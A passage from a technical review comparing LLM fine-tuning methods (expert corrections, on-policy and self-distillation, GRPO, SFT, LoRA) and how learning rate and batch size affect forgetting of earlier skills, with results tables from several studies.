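DAgger inspired this method, but the expert finishes the task instead of labelling single steps. This means tests can check the outcome, but DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

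Lauffer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The student had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's trajectories. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Further training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
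| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The smaller mixture beat 3,000 expert trajectories by three points, or 15 issues, with about two-thirds as many examples. Chance could account for some of that lead. It's also unclear whether the corrections taught the model to recover from errors. When GPT-5 sorted the failed attempts by cause, the agent had submitted nothing in 17.8% of failures after training on the mixture and 17.6% after training on expert trajectories alone. For both models, about half of those cases were loops.

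When Lauffer and colleagues included the student's own turns in the loss, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, even though every trajectory passed the tests. SFT on the 32-billion-parameter student's complete successful attempts also made it much worse. A successful attempt can contain many bad turns, such as a long search in the wrong file, and SFT reinforces them all.

*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect on execution in a much smaller model, Meta's 2.5-billion-parameter model for phones. The researchers tested the same kind of takeover on tool-use tasks, again training on the teacher's part with the ordinary SFT loss. Tool-execution errors fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of the steps that ran a tool, and repetition of failed actions fell from 74% to 8%. Accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, rose from 14.25% to 30.75%.

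These results fit the idea that the student learned to recover, but Zhao and colleagues don't say which model produced the 7.63%. They also didn't compare takeovers with an equal number of complete teacher demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from general practice in calling tools.

Keeping only the takeovers that succeeded lowered BFCL accuracy to 16.50%. That filter left 4,082 of 12,180 episodes and removed many of the hardest recoveries, so the student trained on less data and easier examples. Lauffer and colleagues also filtered for success, but their expert solved 62% of the first set of problems, so they lost a smaller share of their data.

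The main cost is running the expert in a live environment, often for dozens of turns per example. But the developer needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a closed model. The student's part of each trajectory also becomes outdated as training changes the student. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in rounds, which would add to the cost.

### On-policy distillation

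On-policy distillation leaves all the writing to the student, and the teacher only supplies next-token probabilities. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-OPD*, credit the method to a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. If $\pi_T$ is the teacher, a common form of the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

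Other versions reverse the order of the two distributions. Training treats the student's text as fixed, so the gradient with respect to the logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. The gradient is (0.35, −0.4, 0.05). A demonstration containing the second token would give (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), which pushes the first token's logit down twice as hard. The teacher's probabilities include the information that the first token is also a reasonable choice, which a single demonstration leaves out.

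Besides DeepSeek-V4 and the other recent models that use this method, *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) mentions MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, which learn from several teachers.

MobileLLM-R2 shows what distillation can add after SFT. Its developers generated 812,000 student responses, each up to 30,000 tokens long, and trained on them for one epoch. Because the student generated them all before training began, they became slightly off-policy as training went on. The table gives scores after general SFT, after a second SFT stage on reasoning and agent tasks, and after distillation.

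| Benchmark | General SFT | Second SFT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 50.0% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| IFEval | 68.6% | 52.5% | 67.1% |
| BFCL-Parity (agent tasks) | 82.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The second SFT stage lowered the IFEval score by 16 points, and distillation restored nearly all of them using only prompts about mathematics, code and agent tasks. This suggests that SFT had suppressed instruction following rather than erased it, although the teacher could have retaught some of it through those prompts. The BFCL-Parity score recovered much less.

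Distillation can also do serious damage if the student isn't ready for it. Zhao and colleagues varied the second SFT stage and averaged accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

| SFT data | Before distillation | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat template | 43.4% | 17.1% |
| Teacher's chat template | 49.0% | 36.8% |
| Teacher's template, with 25% of solutions rewritten by the teacher | 43.9% | 54.9% |

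The data that gave the best score after SFT gave a much worse one after distillation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the teacher gives poor guidance on responses written in an unfamiliar format or style. In a separate test, a student trained without teacher-written (off-policy) solutions fell from 41.2% to 26.7% in its first round, but reached 54.2% by the fourth. Including some of those solutions therefore saved about three rounds of generation and training.

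### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Ordinary on-policy distillation needs a teacher whose probabilities the developer can see, and preferably one that uses the same tokeniser. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, remove the need for a separate teacher. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses a copy of the student that has a demonstration in its prompt. If $c$ is the demonstration and $\phi$ stands for the teacher's parameters, the loss is

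$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student sees only the question and writes one response.
2. The teacher sees the question, the demonstration and a request for a response of its own. It then supplies probabilities for each token of the student's response.
3. The software updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
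4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's: $\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a small number.

Using a frozen copy of the base model as the teacher kept training stable but gave worse results, because the copy didn't incorporate what the student learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. The teacher is therefore a moving average of the student. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with the student's distribution first, as above, but report that the opposite order worked best in practice.

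They also interpret SDFT as RL with a reward implied by the demonstration. If the ideal policy for RL with a KL penalty behaves like the teacher, then up to constants the reward is

$$r(x, y, c) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

A response earns a positive reward if the model assigns it a higher probability after seeing the demonstration. This works only if the model can use the demonstration well while staying close to its usual behaviour. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with demonstrations. The 100% is unsurprising because the demonstrations contained the right tool calls. The model's divergence from the base model is more informative, at 0.68 with a demonstration compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

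Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in sequence. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With SFT, its performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. The researchers chose every method's settings by accuracy on the new task, not by retention. Later work with retuned SFT tests how much this matters.

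On the tool-use task, SFT on samples from the same kind of teacher and distillation on a fixed set of those samples both did better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT. So part of SDFT's gain seems to come from having the student generate the responses.

In another test, the model learned facts about natural disasters in 2025. SDFT got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. But the prompt for SDFT's teacher included the source article as well as the answer, while SFT trained on questions and answers alone. With only the article in the teacher's prompt, SDFT scored 75%, and with only the answer it scored even lower. So its advantage here depended on the extra information in that prompt.

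SDFT can also help when demonstrations contain answers without reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical data of this kind. SFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, and responses still averaged 4,180 tokens because the teacher still reasoned at length.

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a base model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly prevented this.

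### Reinforcement learning on the same prompts

RL needs a reward but no teacher or demonstrations. To test whether its advantage comes from the data or the algorithm, *Is it RL or Data?* ran GRPO on the same puzzles and with the same checker as filtered SFT. GRPO made 64 attempts per step for 300 steps, or 19,200 in all. On 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, it reached 77.8% test accuracy, 10.9 points above SFT's 66.9%. It led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two sets of 100 problems, where both methods had the same number of attempts. Poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain these gaps, because SFT had 27 tuning runs and GRPO had none.

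The choice of problems doesn't seem to explain the lead either. GRPO in effect trains only on problems of intermediate difficulty, but restricting SFT to such problems didn't help. SFT scored 66.9% when trained on the 73 selected problems and 69.6% when trained on the full mixed set.

Three rounds of SFT with new answers closed only part of GRPO's lead, leaving a gap of 7.7 points. That gap could come from even fresher data, since GRPO sampled new attempts 300 times, or from the negative weights GRPO gives to failed attempts.

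Another possible cause is how GRPO weights successes. It gives a correct attempt a weight of about 2.65 if it is the only success in eight, but 0.38 if seven of the eight succeed. Filtered SFT counts every correct answer equally, so easy problems dominate. The results fit this explanation, because GRPO's gains were largest on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of those, the SFT models solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO model trained on the 73 problems solved 52.7%.

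GRPO did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. These results come from one artificial task and one 4-billion-parameter model, so the size of GRPO's lead may not be the same for other tasks or models.

### When a teacher's scores mislead

On-policy distillation depends on the teacher giving useful probabilities after text it didn't write. This is less certain in long tasks, where an early mistake changes what the environment returns and later histories may look like nothing the teacher would produce. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a teacher may penalise a good action because the wording differs from its own, and that repetition already in the text can lead the teacher to assign higher probability to more repetition.

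Feedback on single tokens may also come too late, because it can't undo an action that has already changed the environment. In the MobileLLM-R2 experiments, on-policy distillation raised multi-turn BFCL accuracy from 14.25% to 19.00%. Training on one corrected turn at a time raised it to 24.88%, and training on attempts where the teacher takes over and finishes the task raised it to 30.75%. Distillation used more than twice as many training tokens as the full takeovers, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its lower score. But the methods used different loss functions, which may account for some of the gap.

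Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DASH-OPD* that ordinary on-policy distillation barely helped a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. The student's success rate rose from 16.21% to 16.36%, while the teacher's was 23.01%. The paper's method raised the student's rate to 22.40%. It hands control to the teacher when the two models have disagreed unusually strongly over several turns, or when the student gets stuck, and hands it back when the models agree more closely.

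That failure may be specific to the setup. Zhao and Yu distilled a different version of the teacher into a Qwen3 student of the same size, also on ScienceWorld, and the student's success rate rose from 9.0% to 38.0%. They also used different prompts and a different set of test tasks.

Zhao and Yu also challenge the idea that teachers give poor advice because they can't act well in the states the student reaches. They took the late states where an untrained student disagreed most with its teacher and had the teacher take over eight times from each. In all three environments, the teacher succeeded more often than the student had from the same states. The last column shows how many of the tasks the student had failed were completed by a teacher takeover.

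| Environment | Student succeeded | Teacher succeeded | Lost tasks rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher is modestly better than the student and, like the student, usually failed on WebShop. But it could often finish tasks from states where its token scores trained the student poorly. After ordinary distillation, the student ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks and more than half of WebShop tasks.

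Zhao and Yu think this happens because the teacher scores each token without information about how the attempt ends. Looking around once more is reasonable at almost any point, so the teacher doesn't penalise it, even though a student that keeps looking will run out of turns. When they added a successful takeover to the teacher's prompt, the probability of the student's hedging and searching words fell about two to three times as much as the probability of its other words.

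They use this effect to retrain the teacher before distillation. First, with a successful takeover in its prompt, the teacher scores the student's attempts. They then fine-tune a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without the takeover, and use that copy for ordinary distillation. With a 9-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the student's success rate after distillation rose from 65.8% to 81.9% on ALFWorld and from 34.6% to 55.9% on WebShop. The method needs up to 19,200 extra takeovers, and each result comes from a single training run.

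Zhou and colleagues instead try to reduce the influence of bad advice. Their teacher model rates whether the student needs no correction, a weak one or a strong one on each turn. The method then gives less weight to turns where the teacher has low confidence, meaning its token probabilities are spread out. The method improved success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks by up to 13.3% relative to ordinary distillation. But low confidence is only a rough sign of bad advice. If the teacher assigns high probability to another unnecessary search, weighting by confidence won't discourage the delay.

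### Behaviour the student never produces

Demonstrations can teach behaviour that is missing from the student's own attempts. When Zhao and colleagues ran the second SFT stage on mathematics, code and science reasoning alone, MobileLLM-R2 resolved 0.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Adding demonstrations of agents at work raised this to 27.0%, with little change in its mathematics performance. Without those demonstrations, RL would have had almost nothing to reinforce, because the model never resolved an issue.

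SDFT has a similar weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to train a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning first. The student has to produce the start of a new behaviour before the teacher can score the rest, and the teacher is a copy of the same model with the same tendencies.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, analyze this trade-off theoretically by modeling reasoning as a path through a network of possible steps. In their model, self-distillation changes the student's choices only at the few key steps that a hint identifies, while SFT changes every choice along the demonstrated path and can overwrite choices that other tasks need. But if pretraining left the student with too narrow a range of paths, self-distillation may never teach some of the steps it needs. The contrast comes partly from their assumption that SFT gets the full path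 and self-distillation gets only the key steps. In actual SDFT, the teacher sees the whole demonstration.

On-policy distillation can go slightly beyond what the student samples, because training on the teacher's full set of probabilities can make a token more likely even if the student didn't choose it. But the student gets no training on what follows that token until it writes the token itself. Suppose a solution depends on five choices, each of which the student makes 1% of the time. The student will make all five in about one attempt in ten billion, while a single demonstration trains it on all five.

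## How much forgetting comes from training settings rather than from SFT itself?

SFT can teach behaviour that a model would almost never produce by itself, so it matters whether developers can avoid the forgetting that often comes with it. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that developers mostly can. They reran several experiments that had been used to argue for on-policy training, changing SFT's learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, and its batch size, the number of examples behind each update.

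### Rerunning the earlier comparisons

One rerun used the tool-use task on which Shenfeld and colleagues had compared SFT with SDFT, their on-policy method. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.2% on this task and averaged 65.0% on six tests of earlier skills. SFT with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 raised tool use to 67.4% but lowered the average on earlier skills to 54.3%. With a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, tool use reached 66.3% and the average on earlier skills was 63.5%. The second run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on earlier skills. A developer who looked only at the tool-use test would have chosen the first run, despite its larger loss of earlier skills.

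Some scores fell much more than others. In the harsher run, IFEval fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while MMLU fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%. In Joshi and colleagues' main experiments, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that need a written response and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. This looks more like suppressed behaviour than lost knowledge, though they didn't check by trying other prompts or brief retraining.

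They also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons of SFT with GRPO. The table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on five other tests, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | SFT, earlier settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
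| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The new settings removed at least 81% of the loss of earlier skills in every row, and all of it in the first. In the two IFEval rows, some of that reduction came from learning less. The 1-billion-parameter model still kept more of its earlier skills with GRPO than with SFT, while the 8-billion-parameter model kept them about equally well with either method. This hints that on-policy training matters more for small models, but the evidence comes from one model family and two tasks. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, a number puzzle on which SFT had also badly damaged earlier skills, because the released demonstrations contain no reasoning.

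Chen and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate reduced the gain along with the forgetting. The smaller batches may explain why most of the gain remained here. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a batch of 16 gives eight times as many updates as a batch of 128, so the weights can still change somewhat even when each update is small. More passes did not fully make up for a low learning rate. On chemistry questions, a third pass at a low rate added a little, but the result still trailed the best two-pass runs.

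### SFT and SDFT under the same selection rule

For their main comparison, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam. They tried SFT with seven learning rates and three batch sizes, or 21 configurations. SDFT got 42, because they also varied how fast its teacher follows the student. Write $\Delta_L$ for the gain on the new task and $\Delta_R$ for the change in average accuracy over nine earlier abilities, which is negative if the model forgets. They chose the configuration with the highest

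$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R,$$

measured on validation questions, and reported its scores on separate test questions. (The tool-use test was too small to split, so it served both purposes.) They then repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model. Each entry gives the gain and then the change in earlier abilities.

| Task | SFT, 7B | SDFT, 7B | SFT, 14B | SDFT, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
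| Chemistry | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 | +26.5 / −1.3 | +29.8 / −3.1 |
| Tool use | +28.5 / −2.8 | +28.5 / −2.1 | +7.6 / −1.6 | +6.9 / −2.0 |
| Bar exam | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 | +19.9 / −5.3 | +24.6 / −3.0 |

On chemistry and tool use, neither method is clearly better on these numbers. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less at both model sizes, but the size of its lead depends on how much forgetting the developer allows. With at most 3 points of average loss allowed, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 18.5 points on the bar exam with SDFT and 7.3 with SFT. With a limit of 2 points, the gains were 8.6 and 7.3. Many of the bar-exam test questions reword training questions, so these gains are partly recall.

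SDFT also tolerated a wider range of settings. The learning rate had to rise further than with SFT to turn mild forgetting into a loss of more than 12 points, and beyond that point SDFT usually lost less than SFT. But SDFT still needed a check on earlier skills. When Joshi and colleagues chose its settings by bar-exam score alone, the model gained an extra 0.1 points on the exam and lost another 3.1 elsewhere. When they chose SFT's settings by chemistry score alone, the model gained an extra 2.2 points on chemistry and lost another 7.1 elsewhere.

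The averages understate how much both methods harmed individual skills. After SFT on chemistry, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 9 points on IFEval but gained almost 6 on programming, and its average loss of 1.4 points combines these changes. With SDFT, it lost nearly 16 points on IFEval. After training on the bar exam, the model lost about 23 points on IFEval with either method, while its mathematics score fell by 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT. A developer who needs to preserve a particular skill should test that skill separately.

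### Finding good settings cheaply

Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect forgetting during training without testing old skills. They checked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none of these separated the disastrous runs from the harmless ones. They don't report trying the KL divergence from the base model on the new prompts, which also needs no old test questions. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, it predicted forgetting much better than weight change did.

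Testing can be cheaper, though. Three tests (MMLU, MATH and one on refusing harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as all nine, for both methods and all three tasks. Joshi and colleagues picked this trio using the chemistry runs, so the agreement on the other two tasks is a real check. They also propose a search that evaluates far fewer configurations:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate.
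2. If average accuracy on earlier skills falls by more than 2 points, try lower rates. Otherwise try higher ones. Halve the remaining range each time.
3. Take the configuration with the best $U$ so far and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If that helps, repeat the search there, and if not, stop.

The search used three tests to cover seven learning rates and a fourth to check batch size, so it took 4 configurations per task instead of 21. It found the same SFT configuration as the full sweep on chemistry and an equally good one on tool use, but on the bar exam the one it found was 2.72 points worse on $U$. Joshi and colleagues ran the search on results they already had and designed it knowing that low rates and small batches had done well, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

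### Why the learning rate matters

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a lower learning rate could greatly reduce forgetting with only a small loss on the new task. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations and averaged the results. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ reduced the score on the new task from 55.8% to 53.4% but raised the score on general tests of instruction following, arithmetic and programming from 38.1% to 69.2%.

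The learning rate that did so much harm here is half the one that preserved earlier skills in the tool-use rerun. The studies used different models and data, so a developer can't copy a safe learning rate from a paper. The effect of a learning rate also depends on what the demonstrations contain. When Lin and colleagues trained models to classify shopping results, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶ if the demonstrations contained only the label, but not if they included reasoning. They attribute this to reasoning having more tokens to which the model gives low probability, which cause the largest updates.

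They also derive a limit on the damage. For an improvement of $\Delta$ in the loss on the new data, the rise in loss on general text is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first alone, so the formula doesn't promise that a low enough rate will eliminate forgetting. It is also only an upper limit. The actual damage could be far below it at any rate.

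In an older study, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't avoid forgetting at a given level of performance. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, whatever the size of the correction. The experiments varied the number of steps and the size of the correction but not the learning rate, so the conclusion may not extend to changes in learning rate.

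In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations, using a range of learning rates, until the models overfitted. At any given training loss, the models trained with higher rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's. So the line that Kalajdzievski found is probably not fixed, at least for full fine-tuning.

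Rofin and colleagues explain this by examining a single update. As the step gets longer, the representations rotate roughly in proportion to its length, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. For illustration, suppose a step of length $s$ rotates the representations by $s$ degrees and lowers the loss by $s - s^2/2$. One step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 and rotates the representations by one degree. A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, so if every step follows the same curve, about five of them achieve the same reduction with half a degree of rotation. However, Marek and colleagues report that low learning rates need substantially more training steps.

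How a model was pretrained also matters. Rofin and colleagues call a model sharp if small random changes to its weights alter its predictions a lot. Sharper base models forgot more when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. Sharpness rose when developers lowered the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as most do. In SmolLM 3B, whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining, sharpness and forgetting during later fine-tuning both jumped when the rate began to fall. This might explain part of the extra forgetting in heavily pretrained small models, and it fits Marek and colleagues' finding that models pretrained at a higher rate forgot less. However, the evidence comes from the timing of these changes rather than an experiment, and forgetting was measured only in small models.

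Lower is not always better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning for one or two passes through the data:

| Training | 2024 AIME | IFEval | TruthfulQA (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 64.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% | 79.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% | 61.6% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% | 63.6% |

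Training at the lower rate improved mathematics less and did more damage, possibly because the model had learned to reason at length but not yet to finish with a usable answer. Rajani and colleagues' SFT model also did worse on IFEval after one pass than after three. If this explanation is right, a short run at a low rate can leave a model in a bad intermediate state, which a retention test would detect but a rule of thumb about learning rates would not.

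### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA's reputation for protecting old skills goes back to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024). The paper compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. After instruction tuning on code, the LoRA model scored 50.9% on tests of earlier abilities, and the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4%. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 56.7% for LoRA with a large correction and 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

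Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning to the choice of learning rate. They could reproduce it by comparing the methods only at the rate where each learned the new task best. Across the whole range of rates on GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that forgot less and learned at least as much. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern on mathematics. The pattern held when full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) as pretraining. Other optimisers caused more forgetting.

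Their result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite photographs with LoRA, the model classified 95.2% of them correctly and kept 86.4% of its accuracy on everyday objects. With full fine-tuning, it classified 97.2% correctly but kept only 41.2% of that accuracy, and it kept no more than 55% at any of the four learning rates. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found less forgetting with LoRA when both methods fitted the new data equally well, but more at large learning rates.

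*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tuned six parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, for performance on the new task, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting entirely, since *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) got a better balance of learning and forgetting by adding a penalty to it.

Lin and colleagues' results look much worse for LoRA. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, it learned almost nothing of the medical task, scoring 18.1% against 53.4% for full fine-tuning. But LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both may have put it at a disadvantage.

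### Forgetting in released models

If bad training settings cause much of the forgetting in laboratory studies, models that developers have tuned for release should show less of it. Harmon and colleagues found roughly this when they tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Most showed low to moderate forgetting, whereas other studies often report severe losses.

Averages can hide a lot of change, which is why Harmon and colleagues counted individual questions. In one of Kalajdzievski's tests, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0% after fine-tuning, yet the model repeated its earlier answer on just 67.2% of them. Some answers change by luck, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses that guessing would produce. If a test has $k$ options and accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, that share is

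$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a').$$

With four options and a fall from 80% to 70%, guessing alone would turn about 2% of the questions from right to wrong.

Models trained on reasoning traces forgot little when the dataset was small. With large datasets, the mix of subjects seemed to matter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, showed low to moderate forgetting, while models trained only on code reasoning forgot a lot. Part of that loss came from answer format, because some of these models gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together because the two looked similar, and that similarity mildly challenges the idea that SFT is uniquely harmful.

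We can't tell from the survey how much of the difference is due to settings, because developers of released models also use broader data, train in several stages and discard checkpoints that do badly on general tests. But discarding those checkpoints is retention-aware selection, which laboratory studies omit when they choose checkpoints by performance on the new task alone.

### Whether the comparisons with RL were fair

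Some of the comparisons used to argue that SFT forgets more than RL gave SFT a learning rate ten or fifty times as high. Using the same rate for both wouldn't have made them fair, because GRPO, an RL method, can collapse at higher rates. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old capabilities. RL still forgot less.

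That result is harder to reconcile with the new ones, since both groups took chemistry questions from the same collection. They may have measured different points on the same trade-off between chemistry accuracy and forgetting. Models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained to high accuracy in chemistry got considerably worse at other tasks, and Joshi and colleagues also found that the last few points of chemistry accuracy came with large losses elsewhere. But Joshi and colleagues didn't train a model on chemistry with RL, so they haven't shown that well-tuned SFT would match RL on that task.

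Their reruns with Llama give SFT the advantage instead, because they searched for SFT settings that preserved earlier skills but used only one GRPO configuration per experiment, based on what they could establish about the original runs. GRPO might also have improved with tuning. Its gain on MMLU with the larger model had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs, so the near tie with SFT there is imprecise.

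*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* varied learning rate and training time for SFT and GRPO on image classification. GRPO caused very little forgetting throughout. SFT's forgetting depended heavily on the settings, and the high learning rates that gave the best accuracy on the new images caused severe losses elsewhere. Like the SDFT results, this suggests that on-policy training makes retention easier, though it may not be necessary.

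A fair comparison would start every method from the same checkpoint and use the same training prompts and the same tests of earlier skills. It would give each method its own range of learning rates, including some clearly too low and some clearly too high, and the same number of tuning attempts. It would use the same rule on validation data to choose every method's settings. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the competing method more tuning than its own, comparing one run of its own method with SDFT at five or six learning rates.

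A comparison of methods should plot forgetting against gain on the new task, because a method can always retain more by learning less. It should also report how many of the settings that come close to the best gain cause serious forgetting. A developer who can test only a few old skills may reasonably prefer a method that avoids serious forgetting at most settings to one that does slightly better at its best setting.

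SFT and RL would still learn from different information, because SFT trains a model on a teacher's answers while RL trains it on scores for its own. SFT can also take less computation. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT took 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT, and a developer could use the difference to try more SFT settings.
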